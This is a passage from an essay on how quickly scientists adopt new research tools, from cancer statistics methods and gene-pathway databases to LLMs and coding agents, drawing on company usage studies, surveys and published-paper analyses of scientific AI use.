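In *Transfer of Statistical Innovations of the 1990s-2000s in Oncology*, Vivot, Lévy and Chevret (2019) checked this prediction on two groups of methods. One group deals with "competing risks". A cancer patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer relapse, and an analysis that ignores this can give the wrong risk of relapse. Gray published a test for such data in 1988, and Fine and Gray published a regression model in 1999. The test took 6.2 years to reach 25 citations in applied journals, and the model took 4.5. Together they have 6,727 citations,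 91% of them in applied journals.

The real delay was probably shorter. Vivot and colleagues cite an estimate that medical researchers take about three years to publish after they finish collecting and analysing their data. If that held here, many of the first 25 users of the Fine and Gray model must have adopted it within a year or two.

The other group of methods is for phase I trials, in which doctors look for a safe dose of a new cancer drug. They traditionally treat three patients at a low dose, raise the dose if none has a serious reaction, and treat three more if one does. In 1990 statisticians proposed the continual reassessment method, which uses the results from all the patients so far to estimate the best dose for the next one. Vivot and colleagues followed 28 papers on this method and its variants. Only about half had 25 applied citations within ten years. Of 1,114 papers that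 cited the 28, 415 had "phase I" in the title, and only 110 of those reported phase I trials. Most of the rest were presumably written by statisticians and reviewers discussing a method that doctors seldom used.

Both methods were free and meant for cancer researchers. But a researcher can run a competing-risks analysis alone, in standard software, after the trial. The continual reassessment method needs a statistician from the planning stage onwards, and doctors have to accept doses guided by a model. The old design needs neither a statistician nor a computer. Regulators were also wary, and the US Food and Drug Administration described such designs in its guidance as less well understood. Some doctors may have had good reasons to prefer a rule they could check by hand, so not all of the thirty years was necessarily wasted.

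Most new methods never catch on. *Dissemination of novel biostatistics methods* (Wahlquist, Muhammad and colleagues, 2018) looked at 428 methods that statisticians published in 2010. After about seven years the median paper had eight citations, and three-quarters had 15 or fewer. Altman and Goodman's 25 citations in four to six years is therefore much more than a typical new method gets. Many of the 428 may have been of little use, but useful methods can be neglected too. In the early 2000s statisticians devised a way to correct studies in which, for example, sicker patients visit the clinic more often. This problem is common in studies based on medical records, yet by 2016 only one study had used the correction as its main analysis.

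Wahlquist and colleagues also found that, among papers that were free to read, those that came with computer code got twice as many citations as those without it. Code made no difference for papers behind a paywall. This would make sense if people have to find a method before they can try it. However, only 31 papers had both code and free access, and the team found the pattern after testing many combinations of characteristics, so it could be a coincidence.

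### The cost of an old database

Genetics has the clearest example of what scientists lose by using old software. An experiment often produces a list of a few hundred genes that behave differently in, say, a tumour. To interpret the list, biologists use pathway enrichment analysis. A program looks up each gene in a database of biological processes and reports which processes turn up more often than expected by chance.

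Suppose a biologist tests 20,000 genes and 200 end up on her list. If 100 of the 20,000 take part in a certain process, about one of them would be on the list by chance. She finds ten. The probability of finding that many by chance is less than one in ten million, so the process is very likely involved. Now suppose her program uses an old database that links only 30 of those 100 genes to the process, and three of the 30 are on her list. The probability is now about one in 300. She is testing some 6,000 processes at once, so about twenty results this strong could occur by chance, and she would be right to ignore this one.

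Real databases have grown about this much. According to *GOATOOLS*, a paper on one of the newer programs, the number of recorded human biological processes rose from 6,509 in 2009 to 14,735 in 2016. But the maintainers of DAVID, a popular free website for this kind of analysis, left its database largely unchanged from 2010 until 2016. The old version missed many specific processes and tended to return broad ones, which are much less useful to a biologist deciding what to test next.

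*Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi et al., 2016) found that 67% of about 3,900 publications surveyed in 2015 referred to outdated software. That software captured only 26% of the processes and pathways identifiable with current resources.

If every study had the same amount to find, and the other 33% of papers used current software and found all of it, these figures imply that the field found about half of what it could have. That doesn't mean it lost half its discoveries, because many of the missing processes overlap with ones the old software did find, and a list of processes is usually a guide to the next experiment rather than a discovery in itself. *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018) used gene lists from 104 disease analyses and also found that what an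 experiment appears to show depends on the age of the database.

A biologist can rerun an analysis like this in minutes, but if the old result leads her to study the wrong process, she may spend a year in the laboratory before she finds out.

The people who maintained the website were at least as responsible for the delay as its users. The site still worked and produced plausible results, and nothing on the screen showed what was missing, so many biologists probably thought they were using a current tool. When the maintainers finally updated the database, everyone who used the site could benefit without learning anything new.

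The problem persists. Genome Spot's blog post *Update your gene names when doing pathway analysis of array data* (2023) warns that the standard file matching a chip's measurements to genes has hardly changed since the chip's release in 2016, and provides a short piece of code to fix the names. *Identifying the molecular mechanism of blood stasis syndrome* (2024) used DAVID's 2016 version, although a 2021 update was available. The analysis may have been done long before the paper was published.

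### Why scientists keep using old software

Scientists are sometimes right to keep using old software. Suppose a laboratory has followed the same patients since 2008 and analysed every scan with the same program. If it switches to a better one this year, nobody will know whether a change in the results comes from the patients or from the software. The laboratory could rerun all the old scans, but then its numbers would no longer match those in its earlier papers, and it would have to explain why.

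Researchers also have a good reason to stick to familiar methods when they expect a referee to be puzzled by new ones. A familiar program needs one sentence in a paper's methods section, while a new one may need a page of justification and a referee who can follow it. *A survey of statistics in three UK general practice journal* found that papers in the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, used sophisticated statistics more often than papers in the *British Journal of General Practice*. One explanation it offers is that the *BMJ* could call on a bank of statisticians to review papers, while the other journal was struggling to find any.

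A lot of analysis also runs on scripts written by students who have since left. The scripts work, but nobody in the laboratory fully understands them, and replacing one might take someone a month. The work won't lead to a paper or help anyone get a job, and it might reveal a mistake in a paper the laboratory has already published. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that science is slow to punish careless use of AI also applies here, since scientists rarely suffer for using an outdated database.

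Some of these reasons justify a longer delay than others. A long-running study can keep its old program for comparison and run the new one alongside it. In pathway analysis this would have taken almost no extra effort, so comparability is a poor excuse for the 67%.

TeX, the free typesetting program that the computer scientist Donald Knuth began in the late 1970s, spread much more easily. Agrawal and Goldfarb list it among the innovations that were widely adopted during the 1980s. A mathematician who switched to TeX could see at once that her equations looked better. She didn't have to redo old results, and no referee had to accept a new method. She still had to learn a fussy set of commands, which suggests that scientists will put up with a fair amount of learning if the benefit is obvious and the rest of their work can stay the same.

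### Do older scientists hold things back?

Research on age and eminence only partly supports the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If the claim also held for tools, a field could adopt them no faster than its older scientists retired, but this research is much more about ideas than tools.

Levin, Stephan and Walker tested his claim in 1995. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) cites the 1995 study among several that gave little support to the belief that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. Azoulay and colleagues suspected that eminent scientists might matter more in ordinary research, where no single new idea is too good to ignore.

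"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to map the small fields in which each had worked, and compared these with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a scientist's death, the number of papers in those fields by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The additional papers came mainly from outsiders to the field, who drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

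Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that stars had used their control over funding or journals to keep outsiders out of their fields. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. In some fields, the star's close collaborators could still limit entry after the star died, especially if they influenced grants and publications.

This is good evidence that eminent people affect which ideas a field pursues, but weak evidence that they keep new software out, because a biologist who uses a better statistical package isn't challenging anyone's theory. Total output in the affected fields also rose by only about 5%, and the true increase could be zero.

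Age may matter less for tools, because senior scientists often leave daily analysis to students and postdocs, who come and go every few years. A laboratory could change its software without its head changing any habits. But if each new student inherits the last one's script, even a young laboratory can keep using an old tool for a long time.

### How much free copying helps

These delays are hard to compare precisely because adoption was measured in different ways, including by twenty-five citations, a network connection and an order for a plasmid. Morris and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research, a field known for the claim that evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. Few of the papers were comparable because they timed different parts of the process.

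Free tools did not clearly spread faster than the A-60 spectrometer and the direct electron detector did once those were on sale, so free copying is not enough to make adoption fast. Once ordinary researchers can get a tool, its price seems to matter less than how much work it takes to use and how many other people have to change what they do. In the cancer example, neither the lone analyst nor the trial team had to pay, but the analyst needed about five years and the team needed decades.

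An LLM is even easier to start using than the Fine and Gray model, because a researcher can try one alone without installing anything. Its maker can also update it for every user at once, which avoids the problem of a database that sits unchanged for six years. But these updates make old results harder to reproduce. Judging by these earlier cases, individual use of LLMs should spread within a few years at most. Uses that require collaborators, referees and regulators to change their routines could take much longer, however cheap the models become.

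## How fast and how deeply have scientists taken up AI?

Scientists have taken up AI about as quickly as one would expect from the history of earlier tools. In a survey Google published in September 2026, nearly half of the scientists surveyed used it every day. They use it mostly to read, write, code and analyse data. They use it much less to gather data, which often takes physical work, and rather little to come up with ideas, which they rank as the most important part of research.

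Most of the evidence comes from three studies that AI companies published about their own products between September and November 2026. Only the companies can see how people use these systems from day to day, but they have an interest in showing that scientists find their products useful, and their samples lean towards people who already like AI.

### Whom the companies studied

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Google, Google DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and researchers at several other universities. The team started with 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's LLM. They used software to remove personal use and schoolwork, keep the occupations that do most research, and then pick out the scientific work. They also compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and surveyed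 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these scientists came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists and surveyed 251 of them. All of them had joined a programme that gives academics free access to an advanced version of ChatGPT. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and chose the initial cohort by lottery (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). A lottery makes the winners similar to the other applicants, but people who apply for free AI aren't typical scientists. The lottery could also have allowed a comparison between winners and losers, which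 would be much better evidence of what the tool adds, but Liao and colleagues studied only people who had access.

Anthropic's study gives the most detail on which tasks scientists use AI for. In *AI for Scientific Discovery*, Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analysed 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. Scientists used Claude's general interfaces in 128,914 of them and Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that writes code and runs it with little supervision), in the other 78,135. The study included only personal plans, so it missed scientists who use Claude through a university or company licence. The researchers also surveyed 528 scientists. Most were active AI users in the life and health sciences, according to EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

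To protect privacy, OpenAI and Anthropic had software sort the conversations, and their researchers saw only the labels. Hermle and colleagues tested their classifier on 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels. It identified the field correctly 83% of the time and the specific task 69% of the time. Task accuracy fell to 64% when they left out transcripts that contained the wording of the label. With about a third of the task labels wrong, a figure for one narrow task is not very reliable. The broad patterns are more reliable, since they barely changed when the team kept only the sessions classified with high confidence.

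### How many scientists use AI, and how often

In Google's survey, 46.6% of scientists used AI intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes, and 7.2% rarely or never. If intensive users were twice as likely as other scientists to join the panel, their true share would still be about 30%. The Gemini logs are also evidence of high uptake, because Codreanu and colleagues found that scientific occupations account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. The surveyed scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so a survey that asked only about chatbots would have missed much of their use.

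The use of coding agents is a better guide than these figures to how much work scientists hand over, because someone who lets an agent clean a dataset and run the analysis has delegated a real part of a project. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers with typically male names were twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names, and those at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than researchers elsewhere.

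In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff, Wilmers and colleagues report that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists they surveyed doubled from 20% in March to 40% by October. The study itself may have caused some of the rise, since the team had given 400 researchers free access to Claude Code, and people who agree to answer repeated surveys about coding agents probably become more curious about them.

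An outside count from early 2026 is far lower. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) covers scientists whose profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, are linked to their ORCID, a researcher ID number. About 2.1% of them used Claude Code in February 2026. Even among economists and social scientists, the heaviest users, the share was at most 3.4%. Yang counted one product, and probably only use that left a trace on GitHub, while Anthropic asked about all coding agents and relied on people who chose to respond. The true figure for social scientists in early 2026 was presumably somewhere between 3% and 20%. Use was also growing rapidly in Yang's data, and extrapolating that growth gave about 10% by the end of the year.

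If Dwarkesh Patel is right, depth of use should have risen steeply in 2026. A doubling in seven months fits that prediction well. But it is only modest evidence for his view, because it also fits an ordinary adoption curve, in which use grows fastest once people can see their colleagues using a tool.

How much people use AI also varies widely. In January 2026, according to TechRadar, OpenAI counted about 1.3 million people a week who used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. They sent nearly 8.4 million messages a week, or between six and seven each, and the number of messages had grown by almost 50% in a year. The scientists in OpenAI's later study sent more than 300 messages each, which is at least 20 a week if they sent them all after the programme opened at the end of July.

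LLMs became an ordinary research tool less than four years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. CRISPR took about as long, while BITNET and the new statistical methods in cancer research took longer.

### What they use it for

Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages in OpenAI's study, and writing and communication made up another 27%, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidx (2026). More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban AI in peer review.

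Anthropic's users did more data analysis, but their most common task was still drafting a manuscript, which made up 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. Hermle and colleagues compared each activity's share of sessions with its share of scientists' research time.

| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
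| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The time shares are estimates, not records from scientists' time diaries. They come from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that Althoff and Cristian Alamos built with an LLM and checked against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. They leave out teaching, peer review and other work outside SciNet's definition of research, which takes up an estimated 63.4% of a researcher's working time.

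Most scientists seem to discuss ideas with AI now and then, but few spend much of their AI use on it. Liao and colleagues found that 68% of their scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, while Hermle and colleagues put ideas at about 4% of Claude sessions. Both can be right, because OpenAI counted scientists and Anthropic counted sessions. Scientists in the OpenAI study sent more than 300 messages on average, and three about ideas were enough to be included in the 68%. Anthropic's classifier gave each session a single label, so a new hypothesis that came up during an analysis would count as analysis.

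In about 36% of their messages about ideas, OpenAI's scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had. In another 35%, they asked for help with a specific question of their own. They asked it to propose research questions in only 23%.

Use varies widely between fields too. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code. The AI and machine learning researchers among them are 1.2% of researchers and account for 15.2% of sessions. Chemists and medical researchers account for a smaller share of Claude use than of researchers. AI already does much of the daily work in a few fields and little in many others, so an average across all of science is misleading.

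### Time saved and time spent checking

The scientists in Google's survey estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. OpenAI's respondents estimated that they work about 1.9 times as fast with AI on the tasks they use it for. They thought coding would take almost three times as long without it, and developing ideas twice as long.

These two estimates are consistent if scientists spend about eight hours a week on work that AI helps with, and the same work would have taken about fifteen hours without it, a saving of seven. This is very rough, because the samples are different and both numbers are users' guesses, but it suggests that AI helps with about a fifth of a 40-hour week.

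People aren't good at judging their own productivity. They easily forget how long a task used to take, or that they spent an afternoon on a wrong answer. Xu Yue (2026) reports in the newspaper *China Science Daily* that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville expressed doubts to *Nature* about OpenAI's figures. Glynn thinks AI enthusiasts are even worse than other people at judging their productivity.

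Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its outputs. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on this checking, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, so a typical user still keeps most of the time saved. About 45% of OpenAI's respondents also said that checking and correcting answers limits the value of AI to them.

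In chat logs, Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. We can't tell from message counts whether the other two-thirds of the answers were good enough, were checked elsewhere, or were never checked.

In Google's survey, about 44% of the scientists thought that their bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

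This is some of the best evidence so far for Blekhman and Duraisamy's view that physical work limits research. More hypotheses won't help much in a laboratory that already has more than it can test, though a better way of choosing among them might. But more than half of the scientists reported no downstream shift, and a backlog can be misleading. If an LLM can produce fifty plausible hypotheses in a minute, the list of untested ones will grow even in a laboratory that tests more than it used to. It would be more useful to ask each group how many experiments it runs and how often they work.

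### Are scientists reluctant, or are the tools weak?

Light use could mean that scientists are slow to change or that AI isn't much help. To tell these explanations apart, Hermle and colleagues had an LLM score how well AI could in theory perform each research task, then compared the scores with actual use. The top-scoring fifth of tasks made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used either product for the bottom fifth of tasks, most of which are physical.

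The people in Anthropic's sample use AI for the tasks it is good at. If habit or prejudice decided which tasks they handed over, their use would probably match its abilities much less closely. An LLM can't feed mice or run a sample through a spectrometer, so light use for this kind of work isn't evidence of anyone's attitude.

The capability scores in this comparison came from an LLM, which may rate a task highly because people often write about doing it with AI. Companies also train their models hardest on the work that customers already bring them, so heavy use may cause capability as well as result from it. A larger problem for the adoption debate is that the logs include only people who had already decided to use Claude, so they omit a biologist who refuses to use it, even if it would do her analysis well.

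Lyttelton and colleagues have better evidence on non-users. They recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. In that group, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. For data cleaning, the figures were 34% and 25%. For robustness checks, in which researchers repeat an analysis under different assumptions, they were 39% and 28%.

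Free access therefore made a difference, but in each of these three tasks more than half of those who had it didn't use AI. They had volunteered for a study of coding agents, so few of them were likely to be hostile to the idea. Some may have had no data to clean in those months. Others may have needed training, or may have tried the agent and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. The trial suggests that the price of a subscription wasn't the only obstacle.

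The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked generating ideas and hypotheses first in importance for research results, and gathering data second. These are also the two activities in the table whose share of Claude sessions is well below their share of research time. To explain the light use of AI for ideas, Anthropic suggested that the classifier may have missed some of it, that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves, and that others think AI isn't good at it yet.

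The gap is smaller than the ranking suggests. Coming up with ideas takes only about 7% of research time and makes up 4% of Claude sessions, a little over half the share expected if scientists used AI in proportion to the time each task takes. For data gathering, the share is only two-fifths of the expected level. In Claude Science, a separate Anthropic product for researchers, ideas made up 8% of sessions, about the same as their share of research time.

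### What scientists think of AI's ideas

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, asked scientists to judge AI's ideas directly. It invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to take part. For each paper, an LLM extracted the puzzle the authors had set out to solve and the relevant background, but left out their hypothesis. Twenty-six LLMs then proposed their own hypotheses. Each author received five of these and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's willingness to pursue the idea in future work.

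In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them. Authors know their own puzzle better than an outside reviewer would, so their judgements are unusually well informed.

The models had clear weaknesses. They hardly ever proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that something has no effect. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suspect this is partly because journals publish few null results, so the models saw few in training. Models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors', while the other models tended to converge on similar ones.

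LLMs were also poor at judging ideas. Scientists scored weak hypotheses harshly, while the models rated nearly everything as fairly good. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. So a scientist who asked one model for a hundred ideas could not rely on another to find the best five. This weakness looks fixable. When Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two biology hypotheses an author would find more novel. In a somewhat different task, conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time.

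The study also found that scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, even though they rated the hypotheses no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance among senior scientists that is unrelated to the quality of the ideas, which would support the complaint that established researchers hold AI back.

That conclusion needs a good deal of caution. The effect is small. If the citation ranking runs from 0 to 1, the least-cited and most-cited scientists differ by about a sixth of a point on a nine-point scale. The scientists also knew that the ideas came from AI, and they didn't rate a similar set from people. A senior scientist with a full laboratory and ten years of plans might be just as unwilling to pursue a colleague's suggestion. Yang's count of Claude Code users also fits badly with the complaint,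 because early-career and senior scientists had adopted it at higher rates than mid-career scientists.

Scientists of all ages preferred safe ideas. In the study's statistical model, a hypothesis's perceived probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They would often have turned down a brilliant but unlikely idea from an AI, perhaps sensibly, since a biologist can lose a year and a grant to a failed experiment.

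The models that Bao and colleagues name, such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The team also asked each model only once, without the back-and-forth a scientist would normally have with it. A scientist who found AI's ideas dull in 2025 was probably right, but this study can't show whether she would still be right at the end of 2026.

### What appears in published papers

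Papers give a longer record than chat logs, though they record something different. Earlier studies searched titles and abstracts for AI-related words and found that the number of matching papers grew by 1,293% between 1985 and 2022. But this method counts an ethicist's essay about ChatGPT the same as a paper that uses a neural network to find tumours in scans.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used an LLM to identify AI methods in the abstracts of more than 227 million scholarly works from 1960 to 2024. The LLM first copied out the sentences in each abstract that described the methods, then listed those methods and decided which were AI. Three people independently labelled 911 abstracts to check its decisions, and a test on the full text of several hundred thousand articles gave consistent results.

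By this stricter count, the use of AI as a research method has grown exponentially across the sciences since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. But it is confined to a few topics with close ties to computer science, and papers that use AI are more likely than others to also use conventional statistical models. Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet transformed how most fields work. Rich countries publish the most AI-based papers per person, but poorer countries don't trail on every measure, since AI-based papers make up the largest share of national research output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria.

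This count misses most of what the three companies measured. If a sociologist has Claude write and run all the code for an ordinary regression, her abstract will describe a regression, and the study will classify her paper as not using AI. But a hospital team that trained its own image classifier in 2017 will count as an adopter. The fourfold growth that Kapoor and Narayanan cited to the US senators leaves out much the same uses of AI.

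Scientists could fill this gap by declaring their use of AI, but few do. Most journals allow authors to use AI if they disclose it, but the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann told *Nature* that authors use it for writing far more often than they acknowledge it. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of LLMs in the text. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites estimates from September 2024 that AI had helped write as much as 22% of published work in computer science and around 9% in mathematics.

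Jedlička also shows that the number of articles in the *Nature* family of journals containing the term "artificial intelligence" rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. Many of these articles only discuss AI and don't use it. In the natural sciences as a whole, AI-related publications grew by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. The use of coding agents among social scientists grew much faster in 2026. But papers often appear years after the work begins, so much of the research that scientists started with coding agents that year won't be published until 2027 or later.

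## What keeps scientists from using AI more?

Scientists who use little or no AI cite doubts about its output, a lack of need for it, or objections on principle more often than its price, which they seldom mention. Better models should remove much of the doubt, though some scientists still judge AI by outdated models. Better models will help less with objections on principle, or with laboratories that keep their data in a form nobody else can use.

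### Why some scientists program without AI

In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) asked 868 scientists who write code for their research how they use AI to write it. They recruited respondents, nearly all from American universities, through mailing lists in July and August 2025. About a quarter did not regularly program with AI, and 210 people explained why in their own words.

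The two most common reasons had 45 mentions each. Some scientists wanted to be able to program on their own and thought they would learn less if AI wrote the code. Others had ethical objections, for example to AI's environmental impact or to companies training models on copyrighted work. Another 42 said they did too little programming, or found it too simple, to need help. AI hadn't saved time for 41, and 40 complained of wrong code or answers. Only 19 said they didn't know the tools well enough, and one mentioned cost or access.

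The worry about learning has some support. O'Brien and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Anthropic researchers in which an AI assistant left programmers worse at understanding code and finding errors, without making them much faster on average. A better model would not remove this worry and could make it worse, because a student whose assistant never fails has even less reason to learn. But a better model could also make these skills less necessary, as calculators did for long division.

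Cost probably matters more than one mention in 210 suggests, because the survey did not ask which version of a product people had tried. If a biologist gave up on a free chatbot because its code was full of bugs, her answer would count as a complaint about accuracy, even though a paid version might have worked well for her.

Many scientists also used AI in a somewhat awkward way, by relying on general chat products. Of 609 who named their main tool, 77.5% chose a product of this kind, such as ChatGPT, and only 14.4% chose one made for programming. Just 17 people mainly used the coding agents Claude Code or Cursor. Several non-users complained about having to find errors in AI-written code. Agents that run their own code and fix what breaks would spare them much of this work, and the use of such agents has grown quickly since then.

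### Trust and checking

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 125 scientists for 10 to 15 minutes each. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews, while the technical limits of AI came up in only 27%. The scientists Anthropic quotes describe faults in the product rather than a problem with their own attitude to AI. An economist could not rely on AI to avoid making things up. A chemical engineer found that its answers changed with the phrasing of the question. A mathematician said the work took about as long as before once verification was included.

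How much time AI saves a scientist depends on how often it is right and how long its work takes to check. Suppose an analysis takes her four hours by hand, and AI does it in minutes but she needs an hour to check the result. If the AI is right nine times out of ten and she redoes the failures herself, she spends 1.4 hours per analysis on average. If it is right only half the time, she spends three hours. If checking takes four hours, AI saves her no time even when it is always right.

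A more accurate model fails less often right away, but a scientist can cut back on checking its output only once she knows how far she can rely on it. She has to learn that from her own use or from someone who has tested the model properly. So although unreliable output is a capability problem, finding out that it has become reliable is part of adoption.

Persuading scientists to trust AI more would not necessarily help. In the programming survey, the people who felt most productive with AI tended to be less experienced and to use practices such as testing and code review less. The best single predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code someone accepted at once. It explained only about a tenth of the variation, and some people who accepted many lines may have rewritten them later. Still, 191 of the 868 scientists knew none of the four standard practices that O'Brien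 and colleagues asked about. Some of the sceptics could probably judge the code better than the enthusiasts could.

The interviews are a year old, and the tools have improved faster in some subjects than in others. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved 83% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. A more powerful version, Sol Pro, solved only 31.5% of the tasks in GeneBench Pro, a test of complex biological data analysis. The mathematician might well answer differently now, but a geneticist was still sensible to check all of the AI's work that summer.

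### Evidence about old models

A scientist who hasn't tried AI lately may rely on published tests, which tend to cover models that others have surpassed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate LLMs in areas such as medicine, law and education. Where they could, they scored the models on an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI, then compared them with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

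The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 on the same index. The gap was widening by about four points a year.

Most papers don't give the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. In the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from the estimates, though researchers who report a date may also take more care to choose a good model.

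The papers' wording makes the problem worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis has little reason to suspect that the researchers used a small, cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any tests with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

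Faster progress in AI would make this obstacle larger, because papers would still take about as long to publish. Authors could help by naming the model and its settings in the abstract. A scientist can also try her own problem on a current model, which may take less time than reading the paper.

### Skills and colleagues

Before ChatGPT, the scientists who pioneered AI in their fields tended to collaborate with computer scientists. Thompson and Zyontz found a similar pattern with CRISPR. Scientists everywhere could order it, but it worked better for those with experts nearby.

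An LLM can do part of that colleague's job. It can explain an error message or suggest a statistical test at any hour, and researchers needn't feel embarrassed to ask. This may be why O'Brien and colleagues found the heaviest use among students and less experienced programmers. But heavy users don't necessarily choose the best tool. The typical user of a dedicated programming tool had nine years of programming experience, compared with six for users of general chat products.

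Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers at two leading German research organisations. According to *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, a blog post about the survey, they tested respondents' skill by asking for a prompt that would get an LLM to identify a visual phenomenon, and only 21% succeeded. Respondents with training did much better, but people who sign up for training may already be more interested in AI, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of training.

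eWeek reports that 63% of the nearly 5,000 researchers in a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley cited a lack of clear guidance and training as an obstacle. That is hard to reconcile with the 19 people out of 210 who told O'Brien and colleagues that they were unfamiliar with the tools. Wiley's survey covered all uses of AI and included people who already used it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked only people who didn't program with it. Someone who uses AI every day can still want guidance. People may also agree that training would help even if a lack of it isn't why they hold back.

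Prompting skill is largely skill in making up for a model's weaknesses, so better AI should remove much of the need for it. But judging whether an answer is plausible depends on knowledge of the subject, which an hour's course on prompts won't supply.

### Old models and scarce computers

In *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (March 2026), MIT FutureTech notes that scientists' use of AI models has grown almost exponentially for more than a decade. A few months earlier, the group had measured the gap between these models and the newest ones in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,629 foundation models (large trained models that others can reuse or adapt) and more than 522,000 papers that cite them. They used an LLM to sort the citations by whether the scientists had used the model, adapted it with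 their own data or only mentioned it.

Scientists used or adapted these models in about 1.5% of publications in 2024, up from 0.06% in 2016. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one scientists adopted. The adopted models were also old, averaging 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry and six years in physics.

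These figures make scientists look further behind than they are. The study measures a model's age up to the date of publication, which includes the time spent finishing, writing and reviewing the paper. Size is also a poor measure of usefulness. Vision models accounted for 62% of adoption, and a biologist who wants to count cells in an image may gain nothing from a model a hundred times larger. The study also misses scientists who use ChatGPT to write code and don't cite it.

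Trišović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times larger received about 20% more citations, after adjusting for field and year. If the larger model caused the whole difference, closing a 6.9-fold gap in model size would raise citations by about 17%. The true effect is probably smaller, because groups that can afford to run large models tend to have other advantages too.

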